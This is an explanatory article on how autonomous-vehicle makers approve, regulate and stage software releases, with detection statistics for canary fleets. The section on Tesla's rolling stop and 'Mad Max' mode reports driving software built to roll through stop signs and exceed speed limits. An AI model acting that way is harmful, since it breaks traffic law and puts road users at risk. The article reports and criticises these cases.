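Waymo says it is the first company in the industry to publish this much detail about how it approves releases. Favarò and colleagues mention that Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has published the structure and topics of its safety case, and that Gatik, which runs autonomous delivery trucks, has announced a framework for assessing its own. Their examples don't include Tesla or Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox. A list of safety claims is useful, but readers can't tell from it what executives do when the results are mixed.

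### Deciding what to test again

A safety case may contain hundreds of claims, and repeating the work behind all of them for every update would be slow. Engineers therefore use change impact analysis to decide which claims need new evidence.

Engineers start by linking each claim to the parts of the system it depends on and to the evidence that supports it. For example, the claim that the car stops for red lights might depend on the cameras, the map and the driving model, and be supported by simulation results. When engineers change a part, they follow the links to every claim that depends on it, and then to any broader claims that rest on those. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* describes a tool that does this automatically for a parking system. The 2024 paper distinguishes claims that a change affects directly from those it affects indirectly,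 so that engineers redo as little as possible.

Engineers can then sort the claims into those they can reuse, those they must recheck and those they must revise. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) credits this scheme to earlier research. Automatic links can flag too many claims, so in one method the paper reviews, people inspect the flagged claims by hand to remove false alarms.

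Suppose a safety case has 400 claims, of which 250 depend on the driving model. If engineers shorten a timer in ordinary code, the analysis might flag 12 claims and let them reuse the other 388. After retraining, it should flag all 250, because retraining could have affected any of them. Engineers can still reuse the other 150, such as claims about the brakes or door locks, but they have to retest most or all of the car's driving.

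Retraining on new data about vans can also change what the car does around trams, so the claims about vans may not be the only ones that need fresh evidence. The analysis follows links in the safety case, so it will miss trams if the safety case contains no claim about them.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots in general, recommends targeted regression tests for minor changes and possibly a new evaluation of the whole system when core behavior changes. It also warns against deploying an update just because average performance has improved. This is good advice, but it is somewhat circular for a retrained model, because engineers must choose the tests based on whether core behavior has changed, which they need the tests to find out.

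Comparing the two releases directly avoids this circularity. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests including a claim that the new version is as safe as the old one, supported in part by regression tests. This comparison is more informative than the change-management evidence in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which consists largely of documented procedures that have passed an audit. A company could have an excellent procedure for impact analysis and still misjudge how a change affects safety.

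### How much old driving still counts

A company with millions of miles on the old release would like to count some of them as evidence for the new one. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticize current practice for often counting either all of the old evidence or none. They propose a way to count part of it for a car whose software stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer.

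Let x_A be the probability that the car fails in a randomly chosen winter scenario, and x_B the same for summer. If the car has completed n_A winter scenarios and n_B summer scenarios without a failure, the probability of that record is

(1 − x_A)^n_A · (1 − x_B)^n_B

A Bayesian calculation combines this with a prior, the assessor's earlier beliefs about x_A and x_B. Few assessors could defend one exact prior, so the method uses only a few beliefs. In the example, the assessor is 80% sure that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The method calculates the lowest confidence, across all priors that fit these beliefs, that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

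With 200 faultless summer scenarios and no winter ones, that confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 faultless winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. In this example, adding 1,000 winter scenarios helps only about as much as adding 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios help less and less.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work, and retraining would be a much harder case. Their method relies on the belief that the new situation is probably no worse than the old one. Weather records can support that belief when summer arrives, but for a retrained model it is what the regression tests are supposed to establish.

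An overall failure rate also hides the loss of a rare skill, as the average training error does. If trams appear in one scenario out of 100,000, a model that fails every tram scenario uses only a hundredth of the 1-in-1,000 failure limit in the example.

### UN and European rules

Many countries, including EU members and Japan, use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before it goes on sale. UN Regulation 156 governs later software changes, and the EU applies it to new cars. The regulation requires the manufacturer to run a set of procedures called a software update management system, which an authority inspects before issuing a certificate valid for up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles that will receive it, confirm that it is compatible with them, and assess whether it affects safety or anything the type approval covers.

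If an update changes something the approval covers, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. Otherwise it can release the update on its own. Which applies depends largely on how the original approval describes the system. A retrained model that performs the same functions within the same limits may fit the same description as the old one.

Regulation 156 also requires that a vehicle be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops partway. This requirement doesn't cover a model that installs correctly but then drives unsafely, for example by going around a tram while passengers are getting off.

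The regulation does not require a specific regression test. ISO 24089, a voluntary international standard, adds guidance on how to organize software updates. Sanghi notes that neither document requires a specific rollout pattern, although a staged rollout makes it easier to show an auditor that the company controls its updates.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers automated driving, and UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline. Neither safety standard involves a comparison with the previous release, so neither is a regression test.

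In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules include UN Regulation 185, for countries that use type approval, and a parallel technical regulation for countries that don't, such as the US. Regulation 185 will apply only in countries that don't object, according to a July notice from the United Nations (2026). Countries have six months to object, so the regulation had not taken effect by early December.

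The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. This approach probably suits a technology that changes every few weeks, but it leaves the manufacturer to justify its own regression tests and rollout plan. In May 2026, a GlobalAutoRegs summary still listed "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for further work. A separate UN group is drafting a reference document on AI in vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs lists for submission in June 2027.

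### United States

US federal law has no approval step for a vehicle or its software. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they can then change the software without seeking approval. If a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a remedy, which could be a rollback or a new release. The recall duty does not require a staged rollout or regression test.

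A company that can update its whole fleet remotely may recall software that no longer runs on any of its cars. Waymo had replaced its software across the fleet by December 26, 2024, after collisions with chains and gates. On May 1, 2025, its Safety Board decided to recall the earlier versions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Because the cars already had the new software, the recall served mainly as a public record.

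California requires approval before driverless service begins. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply to deploy, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also submit a safety case that covers the software.

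The state also approves some later changes. In a letter to California's utilities regulator, Waymo cites DMV approval for a new vehicle platform and for the area and conditions in which it may operate. A retrained model in an approved car on approved streets seems not to need the same approval. For Waymo's 2025 school-bus hotfix, the chronology in NHTSA's recall report lists the internal decision, validation and deployment, with no outside approval in between.

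The later 2026 rules seem to put more emphasis on how companies handle changes. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, advises manufacturers to check whether their change-management processes are good enough. This is still much less oversight than having a state official review each release. California's clearest power is to act after a bad release, as it did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

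### China

China requires more than the US or the UN. In 2021 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology barred carmakers from adding or updating automated driving functions over the air without approval, and required them to file other updates with the ministry. In April 2025 it told carmakers to test driver-assistance features properly before release and to stop testing unfinished versions on customers. A national standard for software updates has applied to new models since January 2026. It resembles UN Regulation 156 and likewise requires a safe response to a failed installation.

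These rules target cars sold to the public. They don't require a staged rollout, and the ban on customer testing could discourage one, because releasing an update to a canary group of a thousand customers can look a lot like using them to test unfinished software. The difference is whether the company believed the release was ready, which is hard for a regulator to check without the test results.

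### Should regulators approve every update?

Requiring approval for every update would delay safety fixes. After the committee's decision, Waymo took 18 days to install the school-bus hotfix on every affected car. A 30-day government review would have more than doubled that time. At its June 2026 mileage, Waymo's fleet would drive about 17 million miles during those 30 days with a fault the company already knew how to fix. Companies might also combine changes into fewer, larger releases, which would make new faults harder to trace.

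Without outside approval, however, the company that wants to get the release out also chooses the tests, sets the pass mark and decides whether the release has met it. The public sees little of the evidence even after something goes wrong. In a 2026 investigation of how Waymo's cars behave around school zones and children, NHTSA asked the company for its test results, the software version in each incident, and any relevant changes planned for the next 120 days. The public copy of Waymo's reply shows the questions but has blank space in place of the answers. NHTSA may well have received full answers, but it had to open an investigation to request them.

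Delay is much less of a worry for routine releases. The release that introduced the school-bus fault was dated August 20, 2025, and reached most of the fleet only in mid-September. In August, Waymo could have sent a regulator its comparison of that release with the previous one without delaying the rollout. Companies could still release urgent fixes immediately and send the evidence later. This needn't add much paperwork either, since Sanghi already recommends that companies write an impact assessment before each release and log every decision to expand it, with the supporting figures.

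A regulator with that file might still have missed the fault if none of Waymo's scenarios had triggered it. But a regulator that received such files from several companies could at least notice when one had no test for a situation the others considered important.

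## How a release is spread through the fleet in stages

A company can move a release from simulation to every car in stages. It can start with shadow mode and a test track, move on to public roads with trained operators, then give the release to a canary group and finally to larger groups. The company can use the stages before the canary group to gather evidence for the formal approval, and the later stages to check whether the approval was right.

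Companies don't all follow this order. Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed one specialist at each of nine companies that work on automated driving for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026). Testing plans varied with the function, the data and the available equipment, and engineers sometimes returned to an earlier stage as the software changed.

### Shadow mode

Before a new model controls anything, engineers can run it in shadow mode while the old release or a person drives. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car with a "ghost mode" for this, in which the sensors and computers are on but have no electronic connection to the steering and brakes. Tesla told California's DMV that it tested its technology in shadow mode on customers' cars (Evans, 2018, *Tesla letter reveals how customer-owned cars test AV tech in shadow mode*). Comparing the model's choices with the driver's helps engineers find unusual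 situations nobody had thought of, according to the lawyer Daniel Pauly.

Shadow mode works well for finding faults that don't depend on where the car goes next, such as a missed pedestrian or a slow response. One engineer told Song and colleagues that a model can behave differently after it is converted and compressed for the car's computer, so shadow tests should run the converted version. Timing results also need some care, because the computer has less spare capacity while running two models than it will have after the switch.

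The main limitation is that the new model never experiences the consequences of its own choices. Let s(t) be the situation at moment t, a_old(t) the action of the release that is driving, and W the way the world responds. Then

s(t+1) = W(s(t), a_old(t))

The new model's choice, a_new(t), does not appear in this equation. Engineers can count how often it differs from a_old(t), but only in situations the old release got the car into.

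Suppose the old release waits ten seconds behind a delivery van and the new one would pull out after four. For the next six seconds, the new model keeps choosing to go while the car stays where it is. At ten outputs a second, the log contains 60 disagreements from one decision. Engineers can't tell what the new model would have done halfway into the oncoming lane with a cyclist approaching, because the car was never there. A disagreement also doesn't show which release was right.

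Research benchmarks give a rough idea of how much it matters that a model's choices in shadow mode don't affect what it sees next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published scores for eight driving methods on an open-loop benchmark, which has the same limitation, and a closed-loop one, where the model's choices do affect what it sees. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order, but some methods changed places. The open-loop collision score alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop performance. Very cautious methods did well in the open-loop test but worse in the closed-loop one, where they lost points for driving slowly or running out of time.

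Eight methods are a small sample, and successive releases from one company probably differ less than these methods do, which would make the releases harder to rank. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark on highway work zones, two planners had nearly the same overall score in closed-loop simulation, but one drove more aggressively and the other broke fewer rules. Open-loop replay can't reveal that trade-off, because the recording fixes how far the car gets. This is a serious gap when the purpose of a release is to make cars wait less.

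### Test tracks and trained operators

On a test track, the release can control a real car without endangering the public. Waymo has a 113-acre track at Castle, a former air force base in California, where it evaluates new software before the fleet receives it. By 2020 Waymo had built more than 40,000 scenarios there, including one in which a person steps out of a portable toilet into the street.

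A track test can show that the car brakes less sharply than it did in simulation, or that a sensor has trouble in artificial rain. Track tests take much longer than simulations, and in its 2020 safety paper Waymo described physical tests on candidate software as selective. The other road users on a track are staff following a script, so if the release has started taking smaller gaps in traffic, they may not react as an ordinary cyclist would.

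On public roads, a trained operator can take over when the release makes a mistake. Engineers count these interventions, record the reasons, and simulate what would have happened without them. The count depends partly on the operator, since a nervous one will intervene when a relaxed one would not. The comparison would be fairer if the same operators drove both releases without knowing which was which. Even then, an early takeover prevents engineers from seeing whether the car would have recovered by itself.

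Waymo's specialists supervised more than 2.7 million miles of automated driving in San Francisco in 2021, according to the company's account of its testing there. In July 2026, specialists were supervising tests of a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5 (Waymo, 2026). Driverless trips for employees come next. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Denver was at this stage in July, with public service due later in the year, and eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US* describes employee rides in another new vehicle in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

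These examples all involve a new city or vehicle. A retrained model for a city that already has driverless service may spend much less time with operators, or skip the employee stage.

### What a promotion gate checks

Cars in a driverless canary group run the new release with passengers aboard and nobody ready to take the wheel. A company should set the thresholds for its promotion gate before the release goes out, as Sanghi recommends, because a bad number is easy to excuse afterwards.

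Here is an invented gate for the van release, after two weeks on 100 cars. The conditions on timing and restarts follow Sanghi's example.

| Measure | Condition for expanding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Failed installations | At least 98% of cars installed the release without help | Any fault in the driving |
| Timing and restarts | 95% of computing cycles finish within the limit, and restarts are no more common than before | A wrong decision made on time |
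| Hard braking | At most 10% more per 1,000 miles than on the old release | A car that fails to brake when it should |
| Calls to remote staff | At most 10% more per 1,000 miles | A confident mistake, where the car doesn't ask for help |
| Interventions, if a person supervises | At most 10% more per 1,000 miles | A mistake the person doesn't notice |
| Rule violations | No new kind of violation | A violation that the detection software misses |
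| Crashes | No crash that the release may have caused | A dangerous habit that hasn't yet caused one |

A car that drives around a tram while passengers are getting off could pass nearly every row. It doesn't brake hard or call for help, and it may not hit anyone the first few times. Only the row on rule violations has much chance of catching it, and only if a canary car meets a tram at a stop. A large fall in hard braking or calls to remote staff therefore deserves an investigation too, even though it looks like an improvement.

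Missing data can also make a release look better than it is. An engineer told Song and colleagues that it was difficult to get complete logs from cars in other regions. If a fault makes a car restart and lose its recording, the car may add a few miles and no incidents to the average. Sanghi recommends tracking which cars were eligible for the release, which installed it and what happened to them afterwards. A sensible gate would hold the release back until engineers have accounted for the cars with missing data.

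Real gates seem to be less clearly defined than those in the table. One of the nine specialists described release phases with mileage targets, and two said they relied partly on experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough. Time and money also affected how much testing took place. The researchers found no universal standard for moving to the next phase. Their sample was small, they recruited seven of the nine through existing contacts, and they didn't inspect the companies' records.

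Some companies publish an overall readiness figure. The truck developer PlusAI put its "safety case readiness" at 93.4% for the first half of 2026, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. The figure may help the company track its progress, but an outsider can't tell from it alone whether the missing 6.6% is unfinished paperwork or a problem with how the trucks respond to pedestrians.

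Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo prepares a plan for each release, with gradual rollout across the fleet and in each city. Extra monitoring at the start lets engineers compare the release's behavior with the predictions the Safety Board relied on. This comparison is a good addition to a gate. If simulation predicted 2.0 hard brakes per 1,000 miles and the cars produce 2.6, either the release or the simulation has a problem, and the company should find out which before expanding the rollout.

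### Which cars go first

Choosing the canary cars at random avoids favoring easy streets or well-maintained vehicles, but a small random group can miss part of the fleet. Suppose a company has 3,000 cars, 60 of them in the only city with trams. If it picks 50 cars at random, there is about a 36% chance that none will come from that city.

The company could instead choose cars to cover every city, climate and hardware version. This makes it more likely to find a fault that appears only in snow or on an older computer. But if the canary group faces difficult conditions more often than the rest of the fleet, its results will look worse even if the release is fine.

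Engineers can get the benefits of both by sorting the cars by city and hardware, then choosing at random within each group. They compare the two releases inside each group and combine the differences:

Δ = Σ w_g · (r_new,g − r_old,g)

Here r is the rate of some event in group g, such as hard braking, and w_g is that group's share of the whole fleet's miles. Suppose 80% of miles are in a dry city, where both releases brake hard 2.0 times per 1,000 miles. In a rainy city with the other 20%, the rate rises from 3.0 to 4.0. The combined difference is

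0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · 1.0 = 0.2

This is 9% above the old average of 2.2, so the release would stay within the invented gate's 10% limit. But hard braking in the rainy city has risen by a third, so engineers need to check each group as well as the average.

Limiting harm can also make faults harder to find. Waymo can prudently allow fewer miles in cities where the weather is less certain, but two weeks without problems in Phoenix are almost no evidence about how a release will handle snow in Denver. A company that starts in easy conditions should treat the first difficult city as a new canary stage.

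### Why some cars should stay on the old release

The comparison also has to cover the same days. Suppose the canary group brakes hard 2.6 times per 1,000 miles, up from 2.0 the week before. This looks like a bad release. But it rained all week, and on cars that kept the old release in the same cities, the rate rose from 2.0 to 2.5. The change that engineers can attribute to the new release is

(2.6 − 2.0) − (2.5 − 2.0) = 0.1

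Without the second group, the company would have attributed the effect of the rain to the release. The opposite mistake is more dangerous: a quiet holiday week could hide a real increase caused by the release. The calculation assumes that rain would have affected both groups equally, which is more plausible if the company chose the cars at random.

Waymo says it compares its driving in new cities with "a proven baseline" (Waymo, 2025). The comparison can reveal local differences, but if the baseline comes from another city and an earlier release, engineers can't separate the effect of the city from that of the release.

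The group on the old release shrinks with every stage and disappears when the rollout finishes. A company could keep a few cars on the old release for another month to detect changes that take longer to appear, though their passengers would miss any safety improvements in the meantime. The company also has to count the effects that cars have on each other. If a canary car blocks a street and three cars on the old release get stuck behind it, their delays should be attributed to the new release.

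### Waymo's own cars and Tesla's customers

Waymo owns its cars, so it can decide which ones get a release, limit their mileage and take them off the road. It also knows what software each car is running. Its 2025 hotfix for the school-bus fault reached 3,067 cars between November 5 and 17 through "an incremental release transition process", according to NHTSA's recall report. That averages roughly 250 cars a day for an urgent update. The report doesn't include the size of each group or the conditions for moving to the next.

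Tesla sends most of its releases to customers' cars. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes and accelerates, but in these cars the owner has to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that about 2.9 million cars had some version of FSD.

Tesla usually releases new versions of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software to employees first, then to early-access owners and finally to everyone with suitable hardware. In 2026, FSD version 14.3 was with employees when Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, suggested a wider release might follow within the week, according to Quartz. Version 14 stayed with early-access owners for nearly two weeks in late 2025, according to Teslarati's *Tesla widens rollout of new Full Self-Driving suite to more owners*. A smaller version for older cars, v14 Lite, went to early-access owners in late June 2026. Three weeks later,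 Tesla's head of AI software said a wide release was "likely", according to Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla HW3 FSD v14 Lite 'likely' headed to wide release*.

These first groups can be large. Teslarati reported that a service that tracks Tesla's updates estimated the first wave of version 12 at 16,500 to 20,000 cars, all covered by nondisclosure agreements. The lower estimate is more than five times the 3,067 cars that received Waymo's school-bus hotfix. With so many cars, an obvious fault should appear quickly, as it did with FSD version 10.3, which Tesla withdrew in 2021.

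But the early owners aren't a random sample. According to Electrek, the first group for v14 Lite consisted of influencers and drivers with high Safety Scores, Tesla's rating of how carefully someone drives. Starting with careful drivers is a sensible way to limit harm, but it may also make the release look safer than it will be with other drivers. Suppose careful drivers catch 95 of every 100 dangerous mistakes the software makes, and average owners catch 80. The same software would then leave 5 mistakes per 100 uncorrected in the early group and 20 in the wider fleet.

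Interventions are harder to interpret for the same reason. One owner might take over because the car is about to hit something, and another because the car chose a slow lane. Tesla could partly solve this by comparing each owner's intervention rate before and after the update, and by keeping some early-access owners on the old release. A driverless fleet avoids the problem, but its canary cars have no driver to correct a mistake.

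### Robots away from the road

There is little evidence on staged rollout for warehouse robots, humanoids, drones and delivery robots. Waymo, Tesla and Song's specialists all deal with road vehicles. Sanghi's employer makes industrial vehicles, but Sanghi's article gives general advice, mainly about driver assistance, and doesn't describe the company's own stages. It suggests a shorter canary period for low-risk updates and the strictest gates for changes that affect safety, which would make sense for other robots too.

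The same stages would need some adapting for a warehouse, where robots share aisles and often a central traffic controller. Running two releases side by side there could cause conflicts that neither would cause alone. Updating the whole warehouse avoids these conflicts but leaves no comparison group in the building. The company could use a similar warehouse for comparison, or switch one warehouse back and forth between releases.

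Home robots need different measures, such as dropped objects, unfinished tasks and requests for help. Many failures would go unrecorded unless customers reported them, and a customer whose robot has become bad at hanging mugs might stop asking it to. Engineers should therefore watch for a drop in how often people request each task. Pausing a drone rollout is easy, but drones already flying with a faulty release still have to land.

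### The rolling stop

Most of the measures in a promotion gate would not detect an illegal behavior that a company deliberately built into a release. On October 20, 2020, Tesla sent a limited group of early-access owners a version of FSD that could roll through all-way stops without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022).

*Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* lists the conditions Tesla set for a rolling stop. The function had to be on in the car's settings, the car had to be traveling below 5.6 mph, and every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also needed good visibility and had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

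The function remained in use for about 15 months. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla decided to disable it through a recall of 53,822 US cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and Musk said "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022).

Under those conditions, rolling through a stop would seldom cause hard braking or a crash, and owners who wanted the function had little reason to intervene. A regression test based on Tesla's design might even have counted a full stop as a failure. A gate could catch the behavior by counting rule violations, but only if the rules came from traffic law and not from Tesla's design. Waymo's review starts by turning road rules into testable requirements, according to Favarò and colleagues. Waymo still interprets the rules itself, so it would help if someone outside the driving team wrote these tests.

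A similar question came up in October 2025, when Tesla brought back a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max". Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* reported that users soon described cars rolling through stop signs and exceeding speed limits. NHTSA asked Tesla for information and said the human driver remained fully responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). It is unclear whether Tesla intended the rolling stops this time. A comparison with the old release would have shown the higher speeds at once, but a team trying to build a faster mode could easily have counted them as a success.

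## How much driving a small first group needs to reveal a lost skill

Suppose the van release can no longer wait behind a stopped tram, and no test has caught the problem. The canary cars will reveal it only if they meet trams at stops, mishandle at least one, and somebody notices. For a rarely needed skill, this can take far longer than a company would normally wait between stages.

### The chance of seeing one failure

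Let p be the probability that the new release fails when a car needs the skill. If each encounter is independent, the chance that n encounters all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a release fails with probability p in each encounter, the chance of seeing no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that value has to fall to 0.05. When p is small, this takes about 3/p encounters, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A 30% failure rate therefore takes about 10 encounters to detect, and a 1% failure rate takes about 300.

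The number of encounters depends on how far the canary group drives:

n = s · M · w · e

Here s is the group's share of the fleet's driving, M is the miles the fleet drives each week, w is the number of weeks, and e is the number of encounters per mile.

NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that Waymo's fleet drove 2 million miles a week. In a fleet that size, a canary group with 2% of the driving covers 40,000 miles a week. If cars need the skill once every 20,000 miles, the group will need it twice a week on average. With two encounters and a 30% failure rate, the chance of seeing a failure is 1 − 0.7², or about 51%. If cars need the skill only once every 200,000 miles, the group has about a 20% chance of needing it that week, and the chance of seeing a failure falls to about 6%.

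The 51% is slightly too high because it assumes exactly two encounters. If encounters happen at random, some weeks have none, and the chance becomes 1 − e^(−np), or 45%, where e is about 2.718. The 6% hardly changes. For a 95% chance, the group would have to drive 200,000 miles (5 weeks) in the first case and 2 million miles (50 weeks) in the second.

A bigger fleet covers the needed miles faster. If Waymo reaches its planned 20,000 cars and each still drives about a thousand miles a week, 2% of the fleet would cover 400,000 miles a week, enough for two encounters with the rarer situation.

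The same formula works for household robots if engineers count tasks instead of miles. If customers ask each robot to hang up a mug once a month, 100 canary robots will make about 23 attempts a week. That is plenty to reveal a 30% failure rate, provided the robots record their failures.

### Failures that nobody notices

If monitoring detects only a fraction d of failures, p in the formula becomes p · d. When d is one half, the 51% chance drops to 28%, and the canary group must drive twice as many miles for the same confidence.

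For violations that don't cause a crash, d can be low. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports of Waymo cars passing school buses came mainly from Austin because buses there carry enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, the reports depended on bystanders. Waymo may have noticed cases that outsiders didn't, but the same fault can look much rarer in one city than in another.

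The company also has to record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can either allow a planned movement or intervene. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only the total of four failures, it looks the same as the log of a monitor that missed four dangers. They find that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

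Repeated encounters at the same few places may also reveal less than the same number spread across different places. Suppose the release always fails at 30% of tram stops and always succeeds at the others. Ten encounters at ten different stops give a 97% chance of finding the fault. If the canary cars meet all ten trams at the same two stops, the chance is 51%.

### What the small group protects against

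A small canary group doesn't reduce the expected number of failures before somebody notices one. If monitoring detects every failure, the first will reveal the fault whether 80 cars have the release or 4,000. A smaller group delays that failure and limits how many more occur while engineers investigate.

Suppose the investigation takes two weeks. With the rarer skill in the example, running the faulty release on the whole fleet would cause about six extra failures in that time, compared with an expected 0.12 if only the canary group ran it. Limiting the release to the canary group therefore has a large benefit, but a company loses most of this benefit if it expands the release after two weeks with no sign of a problem.

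It also means that the canary group reveals a dangerous fault only when the fault happens in public. Enough driving to give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure will produce three failures on average. That may be acceptable for awkward stops, but not for failures to yield to children.

### When the old release fails too

So far, one failure has been enough to reveal the problem. If the old release also fails occasionally, engineers have to show that the new one fails more often.

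Suppose the old release mishandles 10% of tram encounters and the new one 30%. The rest of the fleet supplies plenty of data on the old rate, so engineers can treat it as known. They could reasonably wait for 40 encounters and raise an alarm if the new release mishandles at least eight. A release that still had the 10% rate would trigger this alarm about 4% of the time, and one with the 30% rate would trigger it about 94% of the time.

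That is four times as many encounters as when the old release never failed. At one encounter every 20,000 miles, the canary group would need 20 weeks. If the failure rate had risen only from 10% to 15%, detecting the increase with similar reliability would take roughly 470 encounters, or four and a half years.

Engineers can save much of this time by running both releases on each failure in simulation. If the simulator reproduces the scene well enough and the old release repeatedly handles the same tram correctly, they have good reason to suspect a regression after one event.

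### Snow, floods and school terms

The formula uses an average number of encounters per mile, but a canary group's actual rate depends on where and when it drives. A group driving in Phoenix in July won't encounter snow, whether it covers 40,000 miles or 400,000.

School terms also affect how much a small first group can reveal. Suppose cars meet a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles during term. Over four weeks, the 2% group would meet 32 on average in October and almost none during the summer holiday. A company that starts a rollout in August could finish it just before term begins, with almost no testing of the new model on stopped school buses.

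Engineers can handle this by adding up expected encounters for each place and period:

n = Σ miles_g · e_g

where g might be Denver in January or Atlanta during school hours. A zero for any important situation means that the stage has no evidence about it, however many miles the group drove elsewhere.

In a less extreme seasonal change, the winter-to-summer example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. A canary group in summer would therefore meet about a third fewer of them over the same number of scenarios.

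Evidence from individual cities also builds up slowly. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its Atlanta results for crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags had reached statistical significance, with more than 5.4 million miles driven there. Evidence about one rare skill in the city could take even longer.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), which covers the life cycle of physical AI systems, recommends measuring differences between stages and sites to check whether evidence from a pilot applies to the whole fleet. This is sensible for robots too, since a warehouse with smooth floors is a poor pilot site for one with ramps.

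### Two hundred measures and two false alarms

Engineers could try to catch more faults by monitoring more things, such as braking, lane changes, remote-help requests and waiting times at crosswalks. Suppose they track 200 measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm during a stage. Even if the new release is no worse than the old one, they should expect

200 · 0.01 = 2

false alarms per stage. If the measures are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. A rollout with five such stages would average ten. People who have spent a week chasing each of the first nine may not look very hard at the tenth.

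Engineers could divide the 1% risk among all the measures, as they can when testing many robot skills, but finding a real change of a given size would then take about 2.2 times as much data. That is a large increase for a canary group that is already short of encounters.

Engineers can also retest a flagged measure on new data. A false alarm has a 1% chance of recurring, so 200 measures would produce an average of 0.02 repeated false alarms. This works well for common events such as hard braking, but a rare failure may not recur for months.

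It is better to choose in advance a few safety metrics that can stop the rollout, and use the others to prompt investigation. Some events shouldn't need a statistical threshold. For example, if a canary car drives past a tram while passengers are getting off, someone should look at the recording that day.

### Watching the results continuously

Large software services have a similar problem with canary releases, but they get data much faster. Developers at Netflix repeatedly applied tests designed for a single look at the data, which produced too many false alarms. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian replaced these with a sequential test, which allows repeated checks (*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, 2022).

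Netflix randomly gives some users the new version and keeps a comparison group on the old one. One measure is the delay between pressing play and the video starting. Lindon and colleagues compare the whole distribution of delays, since a few viewers could face very long waits while the average stays the same. For each version, the test draws a band around the observed distribution with half-width

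ε = 0.85 · √[(log log(en) + 0.8 · log(1612/α)) / n]

where n is the number of observations and α is the accepted risk that the true distribution ever leaves the band. The log log term grows very slowly, which lets developers keep checking without the band becoming much wider. When the two bands no longer overlap at some delay, the test reports a difference. Developers can also stop once any remaining difference is too small to matter.

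In one release, this method detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, it took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. The older method would have needed 30 minutes or more.

Engineers can use the same mathematics for a robot fleet, but they can't expect results as quickly. Suppose they want to detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of hard brakes above some force, with a 1% risk of a false alarm. The formula requires about 1,200 hard brakes from the canary group, even with abundant data from the old release. The group in the example produces 80 a week at two hard brakes per 1,000 miles, so this would take 15 weeks.

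Lindon and colleagues warn that slow data collection also causes a statistical problem. Their test for event counts assumes that the average rate of events stays the same, which is reasonable over a minute but less so over a long test. For a car fleet, rain or a holiday could change the rate.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a sequential test for event rates that vary over time. The test checks which group each event comes from. If the canary cars drive 2% of the miles and the release is no worse, they should produce about 2% of the hard brakes, whatever the weather. If they produce 5 of the next 50 instead of the expected 1, something has probably changed. Both groups must drive in similar places at similar times, and for rare skills there may be no events to count.

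### How many miles would prove a release safe?

The detection formula also underlies a well-known calculation of how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016) published the calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research organization.
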